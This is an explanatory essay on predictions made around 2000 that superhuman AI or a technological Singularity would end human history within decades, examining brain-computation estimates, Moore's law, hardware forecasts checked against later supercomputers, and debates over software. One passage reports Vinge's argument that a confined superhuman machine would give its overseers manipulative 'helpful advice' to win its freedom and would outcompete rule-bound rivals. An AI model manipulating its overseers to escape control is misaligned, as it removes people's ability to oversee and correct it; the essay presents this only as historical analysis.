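# Predictions around 2000 that human history could end within decades: the arguments and the record

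## What did people mean when they said human history could end within decades?

In the 1990s and early 2000s, a small group of computer scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers predicted that technology would transform or end human civilisation within a few decades. Most of them expected machines more intelligent than people to bring about the change. They often called the event the Singularity, though they disagreed on whether the word meant the arrival of those machines or a runaway acceleration of technology as a whole. Some expected it by 2030 or 2045, and a few within ten years. Other writers feared that the same technologies would let a small group of people, or one careless laboratory, wreck a civilisation.

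### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its best-known form. He presented it in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) opens with the claim that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly after that.

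Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and cleverer than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. He suspected that the routes through networks and interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification, would prove easier than building a mind from nothing, because the human mind already solves the hardest problems. He thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

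Vinge based his date largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for several decades. He acknowledged that only the first three routes depend heavily on hardware, and he gave no argument for when the biological route might succeed.

Vinge gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A prediction of "thirty years from now" can't be tested if everyone who makes it restarts the count. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no probability, and 2030 is seven years later than the "thirty years" in his opening line implies. For the end of the human era, he said only that it would come "shortly after" superhuman intelligence, and he was willing to imagine that this meant a month or two, or even a day or two.

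Vinge was less confident later in the paper than in its first sentences. He described a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, where the participants argued over how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted an estimate by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most scientists believed, in which case computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge wrote, or if the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle were right to doubt that a computer could ever have a mind, there might never be a Singularity. In that case, he expected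 hardware performance to level off early in the 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the design work that further progress needed.

He also listed signs that the event was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would reach the public ever faster. He did not expect governments to be able to stop it, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a country that banned one would only ensure that somebody else made it first.

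### Moore's law, human-level AI and superintelligence

Most of the dates rest on Moore's law, the observation that manufacturers double the number of components on a chip at regular intervals. The people who predicted the Singularity used the name more loosely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, took it to mean that processor speed doubles every eighteen months (Bostrom (1997) is an early version of his paper on the subject). In *Excerpts from The Spike*, the Australian writer Damien Broderick (2001) described a doubling of computer power every year, or two years, or eighteen months, "whatever". Over Vinge's thirty years, doubling every eighteen months multiplies computing power about a million times, while doubling every two years multiplies it about 33,000 times.

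Someone would still have to write the software before a computer with the raw processing power of a brain became a human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do the intellectual work a person can do. Vinge expected this to take many false starts, and concluded that thinking machines would come only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain. Moravec returned to the question in 1998 and predicted that cheap machines with brain-like power would arrive in the 2020s, but he too was giving a date for the hardware.

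Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted general wisdom and the ability to deal with other people among these fields, as well as creative work in science. The phrase "practically every field" rules out Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which was superhuman at chess but could do nothing else. The definition leaves open whether the intellect runs on a digital computer, a network or cultured brain tissue. *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), a list of answers he posted that August, also leaves open whether it would be conscious.

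Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" meant a human-like mind that runs faster, while "strong superhumanity" would also be better in quality. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching one human insight. Many of the calculations based on hardware are evidence for weak superhumanity at most.

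### An older word

People used the word "singularity" long before anyone attached a year to it. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) used it in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, and it concerns technology and ways of life in general, with no mention of intelligent machines. One page later, Ulam praised von Neumann's forecasts of the Second World War and its course, but added that von Neumann had wrongly thought another calamity extremely likely soon after 1945.

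Vinge tied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in a short opinion piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. His web page lists it as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" (Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*), and Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, treats it as the first use of the term in its present technological sense. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, the world will pass beyond their understanding, and he compared this change to the centre of a black hole. He gave no date for it beyond "soon". As a novelist, he complained that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

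### The circle around 2000

Much of the argument took place on the email list of the Extropians, a loose movement of people who hoped to use technology to extend human life and intelligence. The list drew programmers, economists, philosophers and novelists. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get them to examine one version of the idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the list then debated it for two weeks in September.

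Hanson thought the timing was the contentious part. In a post headed *Singularity*, he granted that few thoughtful people would set limits on what humanity's descendants might build in a billion years. But Vinge claimed that superhuman machines would appear within a few decades and transform themselves within a few years after that, which Hanson called a radical claim that few people endorsed.

Even the enthusiasts differed widely in the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged in those two weeks. Vinge thought a very sudden takeoff was the most likely outcome. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young programmer, had written that computers would reach human-equivalent power around 2035 "at the old rate of progress". When Hanson challenged the calculation, Yudkowsky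 answered that he had meant it only as an illustration. He himself thought that, given computing power equal to a brain's and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have a machine of superhuman scientific ability running within five years, or in perhaps ten with much less computing power. In 2000 he helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which aimed to build such a machine by about 2010.

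Broderick brought the discussion to a wider public with *The Spike*, first published in 1997. He reported that some fans of the Singularity had formed a "2014 Club", and that Vinge, with a smile, had given the exact day as 13 May. Dan Clemmensen, a systems expert, offered the earliest serious date in the book. He expected a superintelligence to grow out of the internet before 1 May 2006, after a lone programmer combined the right tools and used them to improve themselves. He also conceded that it would be illogical for anybody to agree with him, because if progress is exponential or faster, most of the change leading to the event happens in the final year, and a forecaster ten years ahead has seen almost none of it. Broderick found this argument persuasive but thought the date preposterous, and Hanson called the scenario wishful thinking.

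These were minority views. Broderick contrasted them with a study that the US Air Force released in 1996, in which more than two hundred participants produced 3,300 pages and six scenarios for 2025. The most technological scenario includes explosive economic growth, global databases and artificial organs, but no superhuman intelligence.

Bostrom made the most academic case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which gave reasons to expect superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He based these on estimates of the brain's processing power, the growth of computer hardware, and the prospect that neuroscientists would learn enough about the brain for programmers to imitate it.

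### Three ways for human history to end

These writers used the same phrases for quite different outcomes. The mildest is that the future becomes impossible to foresee. People might survive and even flourish, but nobody could describe in advance how. Vinge meant this in 1983, and it was a large part of what he meant in 1993, when he wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". Broderick likewise described a point at which the future starts to go "completely opaque".

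Several people on the Extropians list thought it was an overstatement to say that nothing could be known about the world after the Singularity. Hal Finney, a programmer, pointed out that even insects have a rough working model of human beings. Butterflies avoid large animals, and lice and cockroaches live well off people whose thoughts they could never understand. Humans might predict a superior mind in the same crude way. Bostrom worried that anyone who believed the claim would have no reason to try to steer towards a good future. Another member, Michael Lorrey, argued that the wall was really a horizon, which people never reach because it recedes as they grow more capable. If he was right, no predicted year for the Singularity could be correct. Vinge replied that he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, too large to absorb step by step.

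By then Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that the progress it made would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is much easier to defend than the claim that nothing after superhuman intelligence can be foreseen. I think Hanson had a point when he complained that it was also much emptier. In his view, it meant little more than that big changes would follow the arrival of superhumans, while Vinge's dramatic opinions on timing were not part of the concept and went undefended.

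A second meaning is that humans stop being the ones who shape events. Vinge called this "the passing of humankind from center stage". In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good had written that the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual task would be the last invention they need ever make, provided that it stayed docile. Vinge did not believe it would. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He compared confining it to locking a person in a house under masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" to give the masters that led to freedom. He argued that built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

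Humans could lose control without being harmed. Moravec described a future in which old-style humans keep the Earth while machines compete everywhere else. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known advocate of the Singularity, expected people to change along with their technology. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he wrote of human life "irreversibly transformed", meaning that human life in its present form would end. He expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029 and dated the Singularity itself to 2045. The forum LessWrong also gives 2045 in its entry on the term.

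The third meaning is literal extinction. Vinge called physical extinction "one possibility" and doubted that it was the most frightening, but he gave no date or probability for it. Two other authors focused on destruction. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that self-replicating technologies could end the species, and he expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030. The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century* (2003), gave present civilisation no better than an even chance of lasting until 2100. His odds are for the collapse of civilisation, which is much less severe than extinction.

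### Three schools

Yudkowsky later sorted the reasoning into three schools of thought in a post for his institute's blog, cited here as MIRI (2007) because the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. His division is still the most useful one. Each school has a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

The school of accelerating change holds that people should expect more change in the coming decades than in past ones, because advances in technology speed up further advances, but that they expect about the same amount. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky named Kurzweil as an advocate.

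The event horizon school, which he attributed to Vinge, holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a future with better minds will be different in kind. In the strong version, the school also claims that nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do; for example, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue to know where it will move.

The third school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, argues that there could be an intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process quickly reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

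Yudkowsky mainly argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to describe the year 2099 contradicts both other schools. The event horizon school holds that no one can describe that future, and the intelligence explosion school holds that the old curve no longer applies once faster minds do the research. He was harsher about a fourth meaning, which he called "apocalyptism", the vague impression, picked up from newspapers, that some nerds expect something huge to happen.

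Only the first school, in its strong form, gives a date. The other two concern what happens once superhuman minds exist, and someone could accept both and still expect those minds to be five hundred years away. Vinge belongs to the event horizon school but based his dates on a hardware curve. This was consistent because he used the curve only to predict when superhuman intelligence would arrive. For the same reason, a missed date is mainly evidence against the curve, or against the step from hardware to minds, and much weaker evidence against the claim that machines could go on to improve themselves.

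### The main predictions

The predictions differ both in meaning and in the event they date. Some of the years below are for hardware, some for a thinking machine, and some for a catastrophe.

| Author | Year | Event predicted | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, as Vinge reported him | 1988 | Hardware with the raw power of a human brain | Ten to forty years from 1992 | Estimate of the brain's computing power; hardware trend |
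| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes | 2005 to 2030 | Mainly the hardware trend |
| Clemmensen, as Broderick reported him | 1996 | Self-improving superintelligence on the internet | Before 1 May 2006 | Accelerating progress; feedback between people and software |
| Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | 1998 | Superhuman AI | First third of the twenty-first century | Brain estimates, hardware growth and neuroscience |
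| Moravec | 1998 | Cheap machines with the raw power of a human brain | 2020s | Brain estimate; growth in computing per dollar |
| Yudkowsky, in the posts of Finney and colleagues | 1998 | Computers of human-equivalent power | Around 2035 at the old rate | Moore's law, offered as an illustration |
| Singularity Institute | From 2000 | An AI that redesigns itself past human level | About 2010 | Its own plan to build one |
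| Joy | 2000 | Computers powerful enough for intelligent robots | About 2030 | Continued growth in computing power |
| Rees | 2003 | Even chance, at best, that present civilisation survives | To 2100 | Personal judgement of the dangers from new technology |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | A machine that passes for human in conversation; the Singularity | 2029; 2045 | Exponential growth of technology |

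## How did they turn faster computers into a date for human-level machines?

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil reached their dates in much the same way. They estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, projected the growth of computer hardware to find when a machine could match that number, and then allowed some time for people to develop the software.

The hardware part is simple arithmetic. Suppose today's computers are a thousand times too slow. Ten doublings multiply their speed by 1,024, so if speed doubles every eighteen months, they will be fast enough in fifteen years. In general, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the required speedup. No comparable formula exists for the software, and the three men made quite different arguments about it.

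### Moravec's estimate from the eye

Nobody could measure directly how much computing a brain does, so Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with a small piece of nervous tissue whose work he could compare with a computer program. He chose the retina, at the back of the eye. It detects light, and its neurons pick out edges and movements in the image and send the results to the brain along a million nerve fibres, one for each small patch of the scene. Moravec, who worked on robot vision, estimated that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect a single edge or movement. The retina makes a million of these detections about ten times a second, so a computer doing the same work would have to execute a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

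He then scaled this up by volume. The brain occupies about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which he took to be 100,000 times the volume of the retina. He concluded that a computer would need about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, to match human behaviour as a whole.

The scaling from retina to brain is the weakest part of the estimate. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, a thousand times as many. If he had scaled by neurons, he would have put the brain at a million MIPS, and the largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million. Volume is arguably the better guide, because neurons in the brain tend to have many more connections than those in the retina, and connections take up space. But the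 choice between neurons and volume changes the estimate a hundredfold, which moves the date by ten years if computer power doubles every eighteen months.

The estimate also assumes very efficient software. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each one 1,000 instructions a second. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a chapter of his book on robots, Moravec (1998) conceded that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He had in mind programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does as a whole, without modelling each cell.

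Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. When Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers use about 16,000 instructions for each position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and he took the close match as support for his estimate. The support is weak because Moravec had no independent measure of how efficiently a brain plays chess. If Deep Blue had won with a tenth of the computing power, a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

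### Counting neurons and synapses

Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his lower bound. For the upper bound, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), 100 signals a second at each synapse, and 5 bits in each signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits a second, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations a second, counting each bit as one operation by convention.

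Bostrom didn't think the true figure could be much higher than this, but he thought it might be much lower. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the background noise, so a lot of the brain's activity may be repetition. Moravec's method already allows for repetition in the retina, and Bostrom saw no reason why the cortex, which does most of the brain's higher-level thinking, should have less. If anything he expected more, because evolution has presumably refined a basic task like finding edges further than it has refined abstract thought.

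Bostrom pointed out that the lower bound of 10¹⁴ operations might apply only to later machines. To manage with so few, programmers must know how to replace a group of a thousand neurons with a simpler program that does the same job. Unless they can work out these programs on small pieces of brain, they may have to build a complete artificial brain that uses far more computing power before they learn how to build one that needs less.

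Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, made a similar count. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He described this as conservatively high, though it is well below Bostrom's upper bound. He assumed a fifth as many connections per neuron as Bostrom and twice the rate, and he counted one calculation where Bostrom counted five bits.

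Bostrom's upper bound is a thousand times Moravec's estimate. That difference is about ten doublings, which would take fifteen years at Bostrom's standard rate of one doubling every eighteen months, ten years at one a year, or twenty at one every two years. Kurzweil likewise wrote that errors of several orders of magnitude shift the prediction by relatively few years. Even the factor of ten billion that the pessimists at Vinge's 1992 workshop feared is only about 33 doublings, or about fifty years at the eighteen-month rate. These figures all assume that the doubling continues.

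### Extending the hardware trend

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. He considered two doubling times, the traditional eighteen months and the twelve months that recent data suggested. At these rates, the fastest machines would reach 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008. For the upper bound he gave 2015 at the faster rate and 2024 at the slower one, which match the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷. These dates are for the best machines in the world, and he thought researchers working on general AI might wait up to another ten years for access to one.

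He wrote that the pace of chip-making probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, or about 2012. After that, a forecaster would have to look at what was physically possible and accept a wider range of dates. Both of his dates for the upper bound fall in this later period.

Moravec was more interested in price. He expected supercomputers to have more than enough power to run a human mind within about a decade of 1998, but he didn't expect anyone to use them that way. He argued that it made no sense to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human when millions of people could be hired cheaply, and scientists needed such machines for physical simulations that nothing else could run. Machines with human-like abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he put at about $1,000 for the "brain".

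Computing power at a given price had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and about every year in the 1990s. In 2000 Moravec estimated that the brain was a million times more powerful than a personal computer, a gap of twenty doublings. Closing it would take twenty years at the 1990s rate or thirty at the 1980s rate, so he arrived at a date in the 2020s. Engineers had been predicting the end of this progress since the mid-1970s, when the details on a chip were approaching three micrometres. Moravec pointed out that progress had then sped up, because laboratories already had solutions that the worried engineers had barely noticed.

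Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of one human brain around 2023, though elsewhere in the same essay he gave about 2020 for personal computers and 2010 for supercomputers. His curve is steeper than Bostrom's or Moravec's because he assumed that the growth rate would itself increase, as part of his general law of accelerating returns. For the years from 2000 onwards, he also switched from counting ordinary calculations to counting the simpler ones used in neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units loosely modelled on neurons. He assumed that computers would come to do mostly these calculations and that they would be at least a hundred times cheaper. By his own conversion, counting ordinary calculations throughout would have delayed his date by about six years, to around 2029.

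### What does Moore's law measure?

*The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) traces how people came to use "Moore's law" in the loose sense that all three forecasts rely on. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, observed that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years and, without drawing attention to it, switched to counting components on the most complex chips. During the 1980s people began to say that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every eighteen months. By the early 1990s they were saying the same of microprocessor power, and later in the decade of computing power at a fixed cost.

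Tuomi concluded that Moore's law had never accurately described the industry, and that its popularity owed a lot to flexible interpretation and selective data. He also found that Moore's original argument made an odd assumption that manufacturing costs alone determine what the industry makes, as though demand were infinite. The chip industry had developed under unusual conditions, with technology advancing ahead of user demand. Tuomi expected the law to become increasingly misleading as a forecast once those conditions changed.

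In a note to his paper, Bostrom acknowledged that the definition of Moore's law was unclear, both on the doubling time and on whether it concerned transistors or speed. He proposed using the name for growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Kurzweil also preferred speed per dollar. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that this measure had been improving since the mechanical calculators of the US census, through five different technologies. He expected Moore's law in the narrow sense to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

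These replies deal with the name but don't settle the doubling time, and the dates depend heavily on it. Bostrom's two doubling times gave dates nine years apart for the same machine. Moravec and Kurzweil both took a century of data in which the doubling time had shortened and assumed that it would stay at least as short as it was in the 1990s. This was risky, since computing power doubled faster in the 1990s than in any other decade on the chart.

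### Where was the software to come from?

Moravec argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers' computers do. Good programs for reading printed text appeared in the late 1980s, when common machines reached 10 MIPS, and used hand-coded rules to recognise the parts of letters. As machines passed 100 MIPS, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He described similar progress in speech recognition and in robot vision, where a robot could follow a white line with 1 MIPS and a road with 100 MIPS.

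The obvious objection was that AI had made little progress in forty years of rapidly improving hardware. Moravec replied that AI researchers hadn't had the faster hardware. Between 1960 and 1990 the power of computers in general grew about a hundred-thousandfold, but AI programs still ran at around 1 MIPS. Funding fell, research groups multiplied, and laboratories moved from machines costing millions of dollars to $10,000 workstations that were no faster. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and systems that read text, recognised speech and drove cars across the country began to work. Moravec thought chess supported his explanation. Computer companies had lent chess programmers their best machines throughout, for the publicity, and chess programs had improved steadily to world-champion level. Bostrom also adopted this explanation of AI's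 early failures.

A lack of computing power explains well why AI failed before 1990, but it may have been only one of several obstacles, so faster computers are a weaker reason to expect success afterwards. Chess also suits fast computers unusually well, since a program can improve a lot just by looking further ahead.

In 2000 Moravec proposed a route to human-level machines that he said would need no great theories or insights. Engineers would retrace the evolution of the brain, and each generation of robots would pay for the next. Commercial cleaning and delivery machines would lead, perhaps by 2010, to "universal robots" with lizard-like minds of 5,000 MIPS that people could program for almost any simple chore. A mouse-like generation with 100,000 MIPS would learn from reward and punishment. A monkey-like one with 5 million MIPS would rehearse tasks in simulation, and the human-like generation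 would add abstract reasoning. The first stage is a fair test of whether faster hardware leads to more capable robots. Ordinary desktop processors passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010, but no robot that could do almost any simple chore was on sale by then.

Bostrom relied on neuroscience. He doubted that encyclopedia-like systems such as CYC, into which people had been typing facts and rules for more than a decade, would persuade a sceptic. He preferred to give a machine the brain's learning rules and a suitable starting structure, then let it learn like a child, through cameras, microphones and human teachers. He worried most about the starting structure, because programmers would have to copy a vast amount of detail if each mental ability depends on its own intricate, inherited wiring.

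He argued that the human cortex probably doesn't have much specialized content built into it. When experimenters rerouted the visual input of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and species, and humans diverged from other apes too recently for evolution to have added much new content. He concluded that neuroscientists might have quite little left to find out. He made "a wild guess" that they would need fifteen years, which meant 2012.

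The evidence about the cortex suggests that the learning rules are general, but it doesn't show how long people will take to find them, so that part of the date is based only on the guess.

Kurzweil agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient for human-level machines. He too proposed copying the brain, but in more detail. He expected scanners to improve until, around 2030, robots the size of blood cells could travel through the brain's capillaries and record every connection. His favourite evidence was Lloyd Watts's software, which used research on the brain's hearing pathways to locate and identify sounds. In 2001 Kurzweil considered thirty years a conservative estimate for producing detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions.

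### Lanier's objection

In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Lanier (2000) granted that hardware would keep improving, and thought that in about thirty years a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product. But he wrote that programmers didn't seem able to write much better software as computers got faster, which he called the "Great Shame" of his field. For computers to design their own successors, somebody would first have to write the program that started the process, and humans had shown no sign of being able to.

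Lanier's example was an indexing program that let him search the files on his laptop. Ten years earlier it had taken about an hour. On a new laptop that was far faster in every respect, it had to run overnight. This was partly because doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work, and partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, which created a bottleneck. Lanier also blamed what he called brittleness. Software breaks before it bends, so every large program accumulates old code and small incompatibilities that programmers must keep patching. He saw no evidence that Moore's law would improve computers fast enough to overcome these problems without new ideas that nobody could foresee.

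He argued against the hope that software would simply evolve. In every example he knew, the parts of a system that change fast can't change very much. Germs adapt quickly to new drugs, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. If hardware kept improving while software stayed mediocre, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone worked at keeping the computers running.

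In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) suggested that Jaron Lanier try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that programs felt slow because users kept asking them to do more. In 1985, $5,000 bought speech recognition software that recognised 1,000 words and needed a pause between them. By 2001, $50 bought software that recognised 100,000 words and could follow continuous speech. Kurzweil attributed doubts about progress to "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a whole field by the difficulty of one's current task. His example was the biochemists of 1985, who had just spent a year transcribing a ten-thousandth of the human genome. Many of them scoffed at the plan to finish it in fifteen years.

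He estimated from his own forty years of programming that software productivity doubles about every six years, while processors doubled their performance per dollar every year. Between 2001 and 2023, the year he expected a $1,000 machine to equal a brain, yearly doubling would multiply hardware performance per dollar by about four million, while doubling every six years would multiply a programmer's productivity by about thirteen. He seems not to have noticed how much this concedes to Lanier, who would be right that faster hardware was not enough if people had to write the machine's mind by hand.

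Kurzweil's better reply was that nobody would write the software by hand. He worked on pattern recognition, where programs such as neural networks organise themselves in response to examples and can behave in complicated ways that their designers never specified. He pointed out that the brain also grows from a small set of instructions. By his count, the human genome holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than a copy of Microsoft Word. The brain's trillions of connections form as it interacts with the world. A system that learns can therefore be far more complex than the program that sets it up.

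Kurzweil was closer here to what happened, though not for the reason he stressed most. The systems that transformed AI after 2012 were large neural networks that learned from data, and engineers built them without a map of the brain. Most of them learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from each error and adjusts the connections that contributed to it. Bostrom judged in 1998 that this method worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. He also couldn't see where enough detailed corrections would come from outside a few specialised tasks. Language models get them from ordinary text, because each prediction of the next word can be compared with the word that follows.

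### Does matching the brain mark a threshold?

Yudkowsky raised a more basic difficulty in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* had given an earlier date. It put the brain at 10¹³ operations a second and predicted that a supercomputer would match it by 2010. Yudkowsky objected that nothing in particular should happen at that point. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody infers that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use operations differently, just as they use power differently. People who understood intelligence well might build it with far less computing than a brain uses, as Yudkowsky had believed since the 1990s, while people who understood it badly might need far more. The date therefore depends on how well they understand it, which can't be inferred from the growth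 in computing power.

Moravec could reply that programs for vision, speech and reading had improved as machines became more powerful, so it was reasonable to expect roughly human performance from a computer roughly as powerful as the brain. That evidence supports a rule of thumb with a wide margin of error, which is about how he described his estimate in 2000, but not a date as exact as 2010. Yudkowsky's objection removes the reason for expecting human-level AI in that year, but it gives no reason to think a later year is more likely than an earlier one.

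### When the hardware arrived

Bostrom tracked his forecast in four postscripts to *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. In October 1998 he noted that the US Department of Energy had ordered a machine for 2000 that would perform 10¹³ operations a second, slightly ahead of the trend. In August 2000 he reported that IBM was planning a computer, Blue Gene, that would pass 10¹⁵ around 2005, and concluded that hardware was moving somewhat faster than expected. In October 2005 the fastest machine was IBM's Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10¹⁴. That was about a quarter of what IBM had planned, but it exceeded Moravec's estimate for the brain and came within the four-year range Bostrom had given.

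In the same postscript, Bostrom gave a reason to raise the upper bound. The Blue Brain project, a collaboration between IBM and the Swiss university EPFL, planned to simulate a column of 10,000 cortical neurons in fine detail. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain this way would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, roughly two hundred times his original upper bound. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, reaching that speed would take more than eleven years longer. He also reported that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

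In March 2008 he explained that, in outlining "the case for" superhuman AI by 2033, he hadn't meant to deny that there was a case against it. All things considered, he gave superhuman AI by that date a probability below 50%, even though the hardware he had predicted had arrived on schedule three years earlier.

Later supercomputers also stayed close to the predictions. The comparison below uses the Top500 list, which ranks the world's fastest machines by how quickly they solve a standard set of equations. The match is only approximate, because a calculation on that test differs from one of Moravec's instructions or Bostrom's signals.

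| Brain estimate | Operations a second | Predicted for supercomputers | Reached | Predicted for about $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, also Bostrom's lower bound | 10¹⁴ | About 2008 (Moravec); 2004 to 2008 (Bostrom) | 2005 | 2020s (Moravec) |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | By 2010 | 2013 | About 2023 |
| Bostrom's upper bound | 10¹⁷ | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 | No date given |

Cheap machines did less well against the forecasts. In 2022 the chip company Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 4090, at $1,599, or roughly $900 in 1998 dollars. By Nvidia's figures it performs about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second, and about four times as many of the less precise kind that neural networks use. A buyer still needed the rest of the computer, but the card is close enough to count as a success for Moravec, who had predicted the 2020s. It fell short of Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ by a factor of about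 sixty, even on the less precise calculations, which are the fairer comparison with his curve.

The shortfall arose mainly because computing per dollar stopped doubling every year. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, found in 2022 that the performance of graphics chips per dollar had doubled only about every two and a half years since 2006. At that rate, making up the missing factor of sixty takes about fifteen years. The slowdown affected supercomputers less because their builders can add more chips, which a $1,000 budget doesn't allow.

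### What the method left out

An estimate based on the brain covers the computing needed to run a mind that already knows things, but not the computing needed to produce one. A newborn has a human brain but needs decades of learning before it can do intellectual work.

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a figure between Moravec's and Kurzweil's, performs about 10²⁴ in thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. On these figures, training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computing as a brain does in thirty years, yet GPT-4 still could not do the full range of a person's intellectual work. The ratio is very uncertain because it depends on the estimate for the brain. With Kurzweil's figure the two totals are almost equal, and with Bostrom's upper bound the brain's total is five times GPT-4's.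 None of these totals includes the computing that evolution, in effect, performed to produce the brain's starting structure.

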